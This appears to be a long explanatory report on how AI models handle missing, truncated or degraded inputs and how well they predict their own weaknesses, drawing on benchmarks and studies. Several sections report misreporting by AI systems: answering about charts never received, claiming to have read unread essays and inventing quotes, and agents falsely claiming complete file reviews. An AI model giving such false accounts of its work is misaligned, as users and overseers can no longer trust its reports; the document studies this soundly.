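### OpenAI's test with charts removed

OpenAI took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, removed all the images, and published how often several of its own models answered anyway.

| Model | Figures published | Answered without the image |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9% |
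| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 34.3% with strict output rules, 34.1% with lenient ones |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 88.8% with strict output rules, 54% with lenient ones |

The first two figures come from the launch announcement for GPT-5, where OpenAI presented the drop as a gain in honesty. The others come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2. The announcement's figures appear to cover confident answers about the missing images, while the report's appear to cover any attempt at an answer, so the rise from 9% to 34% may not mean the models got worse. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is clearer because both figures come from the same table.

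OpenAI attributes part of that rise to questions with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this rule cannot say that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the rule. A developer who needs a number for a database could avoid the conflict by also allowing an answer such as "no image". GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the output rules were lenient, so strict rules don't explain the whole rise.

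These figures are the best evidence that models sometimes recognise that an image is missing and answer anyway. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 46% of the time under lenient rules but only 11% of the time under strict rules, which demanded an integer. That demand gives the model no information about whether the chart arrived. If the two sets of questions were otherwise alike, then in about 35% of cases GPT-5.2 could recognise that the chart was missing but would still have given a number when the rules demanded one. The test cannot show whether it noticed the missing chart in the 54% of cases where it answered even under lenient rules.

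This happened even though GPT-5.2 was less deceptive overall in ordinary use. The same table shows deception in 1.6% of its responses, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI counts answers as deceptive if they misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, which includes false reports about what a tool returned. CharXiv questions with missing charts are a much harder test than ordinary use, so the 54% and 88.8% are not estimates of how often everyday conversations go wrong.

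A search found no published missing-image rate for OpenAI's current models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from typical user conversations, and the table of contents of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test. The closest test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that needs a web search while the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

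That is a large improvement on a similar problem, but it may not carry over to images. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.2 failed with broken browsing tools about as often as GPT-5.1 (9.1% versus 9.4%), but it answered questions about missing charts far more often. A broken tool also usually returns an error message that the model can read. A lost image, like text missing from the end of a document, may leave the model with nothing but the question.

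### "Restoring" photos nobody attached

In mid-2026, users found that chatbots would also produce pictures when asked to restore images that had never been sent. According to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, the discovery seems to have come from Kris Kashtanova, who posted about it on X. The user asks ChatGPT to "restore the attached photo" without attaching one, apologises for the photo's strange content, and demands "no questions, no explanatory text, just the restored image". People replied to the post with weird and often frightening pictures that ChatGPT had made.

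This prompt combines two of the conditions that made mirages more common in the tests. The user says there is an attachment and forbids the only correct response, which is to say that nothing is attached. The apology also suggests what kind of picture to invent, so the frightening results may not come from a general tendency of the model.

When Gangwar tried the prompt, the two chatbots failed in opposite ways. With nothing attached, ChatGPT kept replying that there was no image, even after Gangwar insisted that there was. But when Gangwar uploaded a blank white image, ChatGPT "restored" it into disturbing scenes. Gemini reasonably returned the blank image unchanged, but invented pictures when nothing was attached. These were a reporter's informal trials, and other users had got pictures from ChatGPT with no attachment, so the trials are weak evidence of how often either chatbot fails. They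 do suggest that recognising a missing image and recognising a blank one are separate abilities.

Gangwar then asked ChatGPT about the picture it had made from the blank upload. ChatGPT replied that the scene was hallucinated and agreed that it should have said there was nothing to recover. By then the invented picture was part of the conversation, and Gangwar was asking for an explanation, which the earlier request had forbidden.

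## Documents and links that were only partly read

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link in a letter to a literary agent. ChatGPT discussed the linked essays as though it had read them. She grew suspicious when it quoted lines she had never written and claimed to have opened links that did not work. When she confronted it, it apologised repeatedly and admitted it had not read the essays. *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025) reproduces the exchange in unedited screenshots.

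The invented lines are good evidence that ChatGPT had not read the essays, because she could check them against her own text. The admission adds little, because she had already made clear what she believed. Models also admit to things they have not done. Lowering the Bar's *ChatGPT Confesses to a Crime It Didn’t Commit* describes how the legal scholar Paul Heaton accused ChatGPT of hacking, using a police interrogation method. ChatGPT denied everything until he falsely claimed that someone at OpenAI had contacted him about it.

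Part of an admission can sometimes be checked. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 made three false claims about a research project, including one about what a program did. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that it admitted this after a challenge and a check of the source documents, and explained that it had invented the claims "to sound complete". Anyone can open the program and confirm that the description was false, but there is no record to check the stated motive against. For Guinzburg's essays, a log of the pages ChatGPT opened would have shown whether it had opened them.

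### How text gets lost, and what trace it leaves

If the software never opens a link, the model's input contains the web address but no page text. The model could detect the missing text without introspection. But an address often includes the page's title, which is enough for the model to make up a plausible summary.

A failed attempt to open a page is usually easier to detect, because the model receives an error message. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a test in which Google's and OpenAI's services had to quote the first three lines of public files. Google's service failed on 51% of the files and didn't finish another 15% because of capacity problems or timeouts. When it failed, the model received only about 200 tokens and answered that it could not read the document, without giving a cause. OpenAI's service did not read 227 files, but in 208 of those cases it passed on an error message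 from its own software or from the website, which helped a user decide what to try next.

The software can also report success but deliver the wrong text. Web servers mark a successful response with the status code 200. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, found that 20.9% of pages with this code lacked their main content when a simple program fetched them without running their scripts. The program got empty page frames, tests for bots or error messages instead. A review of a sample suggests that the true share is somewhat lower. A few simple checks, such as measuring the length of the text, caught 86% of the unusable responses in the sample and wrongly flagged about 5% of the usable ones.

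Partial losses are harder to notice because the remaining text may read well. The simple program missed more than a tenth of the sentences and numerical facts on 17.3% of the pages where both it and a full browser got real content.

Uploaded files can also arrive in part. At OpenAI's rate of about 200 pages to 128,000 tokens, the technician's 1,200-page manual is about 768,000 tokens long. The 110,000 tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise puts into the model's input therefore cover about 172 pages. Adding a second file reduces this further, because OpenAI divides half of the 110,000 tokens equally among the files and the other half in proportion to what remains of each. With a parts catalogue of 100,000 tokens, the manual's share becomes

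27,500 + 55,000 × 740,500 / 813,000 ≈ 77,600 tokens

or about 121 pages. The model could notice that the manual breaks off, but the passages that a search returns contain no sign of what the search missed. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to reply "No information found" if it can't find an answer in the document. From a model that has received a seventh of the manual, this means only that the answer was in neither the opening pages nor the search results. The technician could easily take it to mean that the manual has no warranty terms.

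A file can upload successfully even if the model won't read all of it. ChatGPT accepts documents of up to 2 million tokens, 18 times as much as the Enterprise version puts into the model's input. According to OpenAI's upload page, a user may be able to attach an audio recording even when the selected model cannot transcribe it.

Some chat apps, including claude.ai according to Anthropic, can drop the oldest messages of a long conversation. The model could tell that something is missing if a later message mentions "the manual I sent". Without such a clue, the conversation seems to have started later than it did. Developers, by contrast, get an error when the API rejects input that is too long.

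Other software may cut off a model's input without reporting an error. *Stan* (2026) describes a course assistant that used a small model to extract information from transcripts of 35 thermodynamics lectures. Because nobody had set the size of the context window, the model received only about the first 15% of each transcript and did not indicate that anything was missing. Setting the window to 16,384 tokens fixed the problem. The transcripts presumably broke off in the middle of a lecture, but the task gave the model no reason to check for an ending.

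Tools can shorten their output in the same way. Zhang's own labelling program passed a model only the first 3,000 characters of each page. A model might be unable to tell that text was missing if the cut fell at the end of a paragraph and the tool added no note such as "output truncated".

### Agents that claim to have read every file

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by opening files and running searches. Its context normally contains its tool calls and their results, so it has better evidence of what it has read than ChatGPT has when an upload is shortened.

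*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents report this accurately. The researchers gave 12 models up to five review tasks each, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to state what their review had covered. All the files for a task could fit in the context window at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if the tools returned at least one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns below cover only those incomplete runs.

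| Model | Touched every file | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

A model classified the agents' statements, but the count of files came directly from the logs. Some agents may have passed on false claims from subagents, which are separate model runs that handle part of a task, but this can't explain every case. Claude Opus 5 apparently does not use subagents unless asked, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs.

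Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. It is therefore safer to check the log of an agent's tool calls than to rely on its own account of what it read.

### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify text missing from a document. They deleted about a tenth of the document's lines, gave the model both the original and the edited version, and asked it to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to program code. The input averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved the task.

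The score combines precision, the share of listed lines that were really missing, with recall, the share of missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%. The last row of the table comes from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which reran the benchmark to test whether AI agents can reproduce published experiments.

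| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, rerun | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% |

Models find added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, three models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The model picks out relevant tokens by matching against their keys, which are lists of numbers, and a gap contains no tokens to supply a key.

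To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. These gains fit the explanation, but the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever caused the difficulty.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because the gaps are then more scattered, which interrupts a model more often as it writes out the missing text. The scoring method may also explain part of the drop, since a model that copied out the whole original would score 67% if half the lines were missing and 18% if a tenth were.

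In the rerun, Claude 4 Sonnet's errors on pull requests were nearly all false alarms. Its recall was 99.9%, but its precision was only 28.8% because it listed 13 lines on average when fewer than four were missing. If a tenth of the eligible lines were missing, there were about 38 eligible lines, and it listed a third of them. The attention explanation does not obviously predict that pattern. The result is also weak evidence about current models, since Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025. In June 2026, AbsenceBench's official page still listed only the 14 models from the original study.

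### When there is no original to compare

The technician's model has a harder task than the models in AbsenceBench because it receives the shortened manual without the full one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested a more similar task by asking models to correct lists of acceptable answers. Smaller models were six to seven times as likely to catch a wrong entry as a missing one, and they found only 10% to 15% of the missing entries. A stronger model seemed to do better, but mostly because it suggested more additions, including to lists that were already complete.

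Models may not look for gaps even when they have the full source. *One note in three* (2026) reports on models that compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. They did somewhat better on missing facts when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The technician could try something similar by asking the model to list the chapters in the table of contents and then quote the opening sentence of each, and comparing its answers with the PDF.

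Marking gaps could also help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that someone checking a medical note cannot mark its gaps without already knowing where they are. But when a chat app shortens a manual, the location of the cut is known, so the app could add a line there stating how many pages are missing.

### Context rot

A model can also receive a whole document but use it badly because it is long. This problem, called context rot, can begin well before the context window is full. In a version of AbsenceBench with varying numbers of deletions, length explained on average 55% of the variation in three models' scores on poems, but only 8% on pull requests.

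In the first full run of Benjelloun and colleagues' rerun, Claude 4 Sonnet stopped following the instructions properly on long prompts, and its F1 over all the documents together was 71.3%. The researchers then split the work into chunks of 80 rows, checked that each chunk had the right number of rows in the right order, and repeated the faulty ones. The score rose to 96.1%. Some of that gain may come from the checks and repeats, so it does not measure the effect of length alone.

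In another experiment by Benjelloun and colleagues, an agent had to extract the details of a study from a 55-page paper. It missed three settings that appeared within four sentences on page 30, and the next stage went ahead without them. The researchers think the paper's length was the likely cause. A later run on the same paper found all three settings.

When a model overlooks page 30, no error message or broken-off sentence alerts it. It would have to detect from internal signals that it had used the page poorly, or go back and check. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Benjelloun and colleagues asked the models to estimate how much they had missed, so their scores don't show whether a model could have given a warning. Repeating the task and comparing the results, as happened with the 55-page paper, can reveal some of what a model missed even if the model doesn't report it.

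## Predicting which visual tasks and image conditions are hard

A model can misread a photo even when it is complete and sharp. If the model could predict that it would often misread small print, it could warn the technician before reading the serial number, or pass the job to a better system. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested whether models can predict which kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and which types of image damage, such as blur, are hard for them. This is a different ability from judging how likely an answer about one particular photo is to be right.

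### How the test works

Kim and Moon tested 27 open models, which anyone can download and run, and six proprietary ones: Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The open models had 2 to 31 billion parameters. Kim and Moon took 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks and sorted them into 13 kinds of task.

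Before a model answered any of these questions, it predicted its accuracy on one kind of task at a time. The researchers gave it the task's name, a one-sentence definition and two example questions from outside the 12,855, with their images. They then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of this kind it would answer correctly, using three wordings and averaging the replies. In a second version, they described two kinds of task and asked the model which one it would do better on.

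They scored the predictions on 11 of the 13 kinds. They left out resistance to hallucination because its two benchmarks gave conflicting results about which models were good at it, and reasoning across several photos because the models' scores were too similar. One open model too often failed to follow the reply format, so most results cover the other 26 models.

GLM-4.6V-Flash, which the researchers chose by a fixed rule as a typical open model, predicted that it would score 80% on spatial relations and scored 88%. On visual math it predicted 82% and scored 52%. On reading text it predicted 98% and scored 81%, so the technician would have trusted its reading too much.

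### Level and order

On average, the open models predicted a score of 84% but reached 72%, and 23 of the 26 overestimated their scores. The strongest proprietary models underestimated theirs, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

A few open models, mostly the three from Mistral, predicted 0% for many kinds of task, often with the false explanation that they could not process images. The prompt they were answering contained images.

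A model can also predict its average score accurately but misjudge which tasks it will do worst on. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted that its lowest score would be for finding small objects in large photos, where it scored 94%.

To measure such errors, Kim and Moon compared kinds of task in pairs and checked whether each model was less accurate on the kind where it had predicted lower accuracy. They used the seven kinds on which the benchmarks agreed best about each model's relative strengths, which makes 21 pairs, and gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions were right for 52% of pairs, barely better than chance. Predicting from the average accuracy of the other open models was right for 94%, better than any open model's own predictions. More accurate models were no better at predicting which kind would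 be harder than less accurate ones.

When the prompt asked directly which of two kinds of task a model would do better on, the open models chose correctly only 42% of the time. They named whichever kind came first in 67% of answers. But the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so this habit alone would give a score of about 50%, and the models must also have misjudged which tasks are hard. Their predictions were 7 points higher for tasks that need reasoning, such as math and expert questions, than for tasks that mainly need perception, such as counting and reading text, but their accuracy was 10 points higher on the perception tasks.

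The models did slightly better when the prompt asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead. In 59% of pairs, the task a model picked was the one that was harder for that model itself.

### Separating shared difficulty from a model's own weaknesses

The other models' average predicts difficulty well because models mostly struggle with the same tasks. Kim and Moon split the variation in the open models' accuracy into three parts. The kind of task accounts for 44%, the model's overall accuracy for 36%, and the remaining 20% is specific to particular pairings of model and task. That 20% mostly reflects real differences, since it has a standard deviation of 6.5 points and the limited number of questions would produce only about 1.6.

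A model's prediction that it will score low in math may therefore reflect only that math is hard for every model. To test whether the predictions also reflect the model's own strengths and weaknesses, the researchers removed the part shared across models from both its accuracy and its predictions. The table below shows the method with invented numbers for one model and four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Other models' average | Model's accuracy | Accuracy on fitted line | Accuracy residual | Model's prediction | Prediction on fitted line | Prediction residual |
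|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 50 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 83 | 80 | +3 |
| Charts | 60 | 59 | 65 | −6 | 80 | 85 | −5 |
| Counting | 70 | 81 | 75 | +6 | 91 | 90 | +1 |
| Reading text | 80 | 83 | 85 | −2 | 96 | 95 | +1 |

The first step is to fit the straight line that best predicts the model's accuracy from the other models' average. Here it is

accuracy = average + 5

The model generally scores 5 points higher than the others, so its expected score on charts is 65%. It scores 59%, which leaves a residual of −6 points. Charts are therefore a weakness of this model in particular, even though its math score is lower.

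The second step does the same for the predictions, where the best line is

prediction = 0.5 × average + 55

The last step is to correlate the two columns of residuals. Since each column averages zero, the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares:

partial correlation = 40 / √(80 × 36) ≈ 0.75

This model overestimates its scores by 17.5 points on average and wrongly predicts a lower score on charts than on math. Its predictions still score well because they dip for charts, where the model is weaker than the other models' results suggest. Predictions of 80, 85, 90 and 95 would have put all four tasks in the right order but scored zero, because they lie exactly on the line and reflect nothing specific to this model.

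The real partial correlation for GLM-4.6V-Flash is +0.33. The model was better than expected at reading text and worse than expected at math, and its predictions reflected both. But its predictions were too low for finding small objects, which was its greatest relative strength.

Across the 26 open models, the average is only +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a check, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with other models' predictions about themselves, which gave an average of −0.01. The difference of 0.13 has an interval from −0.002 to +0.263, which barely includes zero.

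Tests on text have had similar results. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports that differences in confidence mostly come from estimates of difficulty that the models share. However, text models may have fewer individual strengths and weaknesses to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates that only about 4% of the measurable variation in a model's accuracy across exam subjects is specific to that model.

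### Smaller, blurrier and more crowded images

The researchers also asked models to predict their accuracy on damaged images. For four kinds of task, including reading text and reading values from charts, they shrank the images in steps until each side was 1/32 of its original length. The technician's 4000 by 3000 pixel photo would shrink to 125 by 94. They also blurred the images, compressed them, covered parts with grey rectangles and added noise. For counting, they used photos grouped by number of objects, from 1–3 up to 21–50. These photos came from *CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which the best of 15 models got only 42.9% right.

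Each prompt showed three examples at one level of damage. The researchers compared each model's predicted drop in accuracy with its actual drop. The last column counts the open models whose predictions were further from their actual drop than the average drop of the other open models was.

| Condition | Open models | Predicted a fall of at least 10 points | Predicted almost no change | Predicted too large a drop | Less accurate than the other models' average drop |
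|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| More objects | 27 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 23 |
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Covered areas | 25 | 23 | 1 | 18 | 25 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 1 | 13 | 25 |

The models correctly predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but they often predicted that it would fall to zero. Many of the questions were multiple choice, so even a model that could see nothing would get some right by guessing. The models underestimated the difficulty of crowded photos, and most predicted that they would count up to 50 objects about as well as three. This may be because a sharp photo of 40 objects doesn't look defective the way a blurred photo does.

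Some proprietary models predicted their own drops in accuracy much better. Across blur, compression, covered areas and noise, predictions by GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points less accurate, respectively, than using the other models' average drop as the prediction. A typical open model's predictions were 15 points less accurate. On resolution, both proprietary models predicted their drops slightly better than that average did, but the average was off by 12 to 14 points for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did clearly better than the average on counting, because its accuracy held up much better in crowded photos than the open models' accuracy did.

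### Learning from past results

A model might predict its accuracy better if it can see how it did before. Kim and Moon added up to 15 earlier questions of the same kind to the prompt, along with the model's answers and whether each was correct. With 15 questions, the average error of the predictions fell from 22 points to 12. When the prompt left out which answers were correct, the error fell only to 19 points, so the models could hardly tell from their answers alone how well they had done.

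Copying the score from the record would have given an average error of 8.7 points, lower than that of the models' own predictions. Even when the prompt stated how many answers had been correct, 89% of the predictions that differed from that score were higher. When the researchers showed each model another model's results and presented them as its own, the predictions of all 26 models moved towards those results. The technician could keep a tally of correctly read plates, but has no reason to ask the model to interpret it.

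Training can use many more results than a prompt can. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on about 1,600 prompts each. The correct answer to each prompt was the model's own measured accuracy or, if the prompt asked it to choose between two kinds of task, the kind it did better on. They tested the models only on kinds of task left out of the training. For comparison, they also trained each model on a different model's results.

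| Model | | Before training | Trained on its own results | Trained on another model's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Overestimate, in points | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 |
| | Pairs right | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Overestimate, in points | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 |
| | Pairs right | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Overestimate, in points | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 |
| | Pairs right | 50% | 68% | 52% |

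Training each model on its own results taught it how well it performs overall, and this carried over to new tasks. The training did not reliably teach the models which of those tasks would be hard. Two of the three models were better at predicting this after training on results that were not their own.

Training raised GLM-4.6V-Flash's partial correlation from about zero to +0.36, but not by giving it information about its own weaknesses. The correlation rose to +0.40 when the researchers instead trained it on a Gemma model that tends to be strong where GLM is weak.

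Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar limit when they trained text models to predict whether their own answers to single questions would be correct. The models' confidence matched their accuracy only on questions close to the training data. On other subjects, it mostly reflected how often a model chose the same answer, which is misleading when the model is consistently wrong.

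### Handing tasks off and saving on images

Poor predictions matter most when software acts on them. Kim and Moon tested this with two decisions.

In the first, a model picks out the kinds of task it expects to do worst on and hands them to a stronger system, which is assumed to always be right. The order in which the model would hand off tasks is scored from −1 (the reverse of the best order) to 1 (the best order), with 0 for a random order. The 26 open models averaged 0.02, so their predictions were barely better than a random order. An order based on the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

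Training helped more here than the pair comparisons suggest. The three trained models' average rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training with their own results, and to 0.49 after training with another model's. Much of the gain came from GLM-4.6V-Flash, which rose from −0.48 to 0.74 with its own results.

The second decision was how small an image a model could request without losing more accuracy than the user would tolerate. The open models' choices were an average of 1.6 resolution levels away from the best one (each level halves the length of each side) and lost 7.8 points of accuracy compared with it. Choices based on the other models' average accuracy drops were 0.8 levels away and lost 1.0 point. Training the three models to predict their own accuracy drops brought their choices from 1.7 levels away to 1.0.

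A model can look at a small version of an image before deciding whether it needs the full one. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this, with the small version using a quarter of the visual tokens. At first they slightly reduced the reward for correct answers given after requesting the full image. The model then stopped requesting full images, because it could sometimes guess the answer from a blurry one. They solved this by also penalising the model for answering without the full image when it rarely got the question right from the small one.

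The trained model used about half the visual tokens and matched the original's score of 79.8 on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. The original scored 62.9 when it always received the small images. *AdaptVision* (2025) describes a variant in which the model requests a detailed crop of one area, such as the serial number in the technician's photo. Both methods let the model see the image before it decides whether to request more detail, so it doesn't need general knowledge of its weaknesses.

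### What the answer probability reveals

Kim and Moon found a better sign of a model's weaknesses in the probability it assigned to its own replies. They gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it whether its answers were right. For each reply, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long replies would not score lower just for being long. For example, a four-token serial number with 90% probability per token scores 90% instead of 66%.

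They averaged these probabilities for each kind of task and used them in place of the stated predictions in the same residual calculation. For the open models, the partial correlation averaged +0.26 (interval +0.18 to +0.34) and was positive for 23 of the 26. It rose to +0.36 when they used all the questions instead of five. Other models' probabilities on the same questions gave a partial correlation of −0.01, so the signal did not simply come from some questions being harder than others.

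Two of the proprietary models make their token probabilities available:

| | Stated prediction | Answer probability, five questions | Answer probability, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.45 | +0.16 | +0.49 |
| Average of 26 open models | +0.12 | +0.26 | +0.36 |

The answer probability also had a weak partial correlation with how much a model's accuracy fell at lower resolution (+0.23, interval +0.10 to +0.36).

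The signal is still too weak to have much practical use. Handing off tasks in order of the answer probabilities scored 0.11 with five questions and 0.22 with all of them, far below the 0.84 from the other models' results. The probabilities reflect some of the difficulty particular to a model, but they are a poor guide to the difficulty that models share, which matters more.

Kim and Moon conclude that models have information about their weaknesses that they don't express. When they asked models right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, the partial correlation was only +0.13. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to estimate its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. This worked to some extent for damaged images, but a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well. The estimates therefore don't count as introspection under the stricter definition,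 which requires privileged access.

The researchers also looked at three models' internal activity before the models started solving. They found no more information about a model's weaknesses in its own activity than in the other two models' activity, though they had little data for this test. A model may have to try a few questions before its activity contains any detectable information about its weaknesses.

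### Is a percentage a fair test?

A model has to judge the difficulty of 100 unseen questions from two examples, and "counting" could mean counting three toilets or fifty birds. The researchers put the questions in a random order and used the first two short ones as examples, which can look easier than the rest. For the college-level questions, one example asks which letter in a picture represents oxygen, and the other asks which planet is labeled E. GLM-4.6V-Flash predicted 88% accuracy on these questions and got 57%, but a person who had seen only those two examples might also have been too optimistic.

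The choice of examples affected the results. With four other sets of examples, the predictions were right for 58% to 68% of pairs instead of 52%, so the models predict shared difficulty a little better than the main result suggests. The evidence of self-knowledge became weaker, with partial correlations of +0.02 to +0.05 instead of +0.12. No set came close to the 94% achieved by predicting from the other models' results.

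The two examples for spatial relations had only two options each, so a model could get half of such questions right by guessing. A model that considers only its ability, and leaves out lucky guesses, will predict too low a score. The predictions of zero accuracy for very blurry images suggest that models do this. This mistake could account for some of the errors in the pair comparisons, but it should affect the partial correlations less, because guessing helps all models on the same tasks.

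The other models' average is also a demanding standard, since it uses real results on the test questions. A model could fall well short of 94% and still have useful knowledge of its weaknesses. People aren't especially good at judging themselves either. Their self-ratings correlate with measured performance at only about 0.3 across many kinds of ability, although that figure compares different people on the same skill.

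### Do the results apply to frontier models?

None of the six proprietary models is its maker's strongest. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on what people infer at a glance from pictures and videos. GPT-6 Luna scored 21.0%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.1% for people.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only one of the six to put the pairs in the right order more often than the other models' average did (85% versus 70%). But when asked directly which of two tasks it would do better on, it was right only 49% of the time. The researchers shrank its images to at most 1.2 megapixels, compared with 16.9 for the OpenAI models, so some of its measured weaknesses may be due to image size.

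Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated themselves, but this may not be true of all strong models. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, every model overestimated its score by at least 13 points, and Gemini 4 Argon did so by 40, even though the models had read the log of their finished work. One possible explanation is that models base their predictions on what their training text reports about AI in general. A strong model would then underestimate itself on older benchmarks that have become easy for it, but could still overestimate itself on new and difficult ones. Kim and Moon did not test this explanation.

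Evidence from text tasks is mixed on whether more capable models judge their own abilities better. On command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, while two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which coding tasks they would solve, with Claude models as the exception.

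Reasoning may make a bigger difference than size. Kim and Moon had turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum wherever they could, so they repeated the test on two open models with it on. Qwen3.8-27B went from getting 21% of pairs right to 56%, and its average error on damaged and crowded images fell from 32.3 points to 9.4. Gemma-4-31B improved less, from 64% to 78% of pairs and from 36.9 points to 29.3. When the models had to choose directly between two tasks, reasoning raised Qwen's score from 27% to 41%, still below chance, while Gemma's fell from 54% to 51%.

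Frontier models still share many weaknesses. On tasks where at least five of Guo and colleagues' models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on visual questions that people find easy. None solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three attempts at each. This score exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably. The models also differed by task. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but Qwen-3.8-Max was better at reading text (62.7% to 58.0%).

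Someone choosing a model to read type plates would therefore learn more from published results for similar models than from asking the model itself, as long as those results come from the same settings. When Qwen3.8-27B was tested with reasoning on, the average of the other models, which were tested without reasoning, was right for only 51% of its pairs, down from 85%. Reasoning changed what Qwen was good at, raising its accuracy in visual math from 78% to 90%.

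## Recognising that a particular image is too poor to read

The technician can learn from published results how well a model reads type plates in general, but not whether it can read the plate in one dark or blurred photo. The model itself has to recognise when a photo doesn't show a readable number, and report that.

In *MM-SAP*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what they called self-awareness in perception. Each of their 1,150 questions had a refusal option, which was the right choice for the 400 about things the picture did not show. They did not vary image quality, so the test couldn't show how bad a photo must be before a model stops answering.

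### Adding fog until models fail

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photos, most of them outdoor scenes. They estimated how far away each part of a scene was and calculated how much of its light would get through:

share of light reaching the camera = e^(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

Visibility here means the distance at which 2% of the light gets through. The researchers halved it seven times, from 250 metres to just under 2. The scenes had a typical depth of 13.8 metres. At that distance, 42% of an object's light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, but only 3% when it is 15.6 metres.

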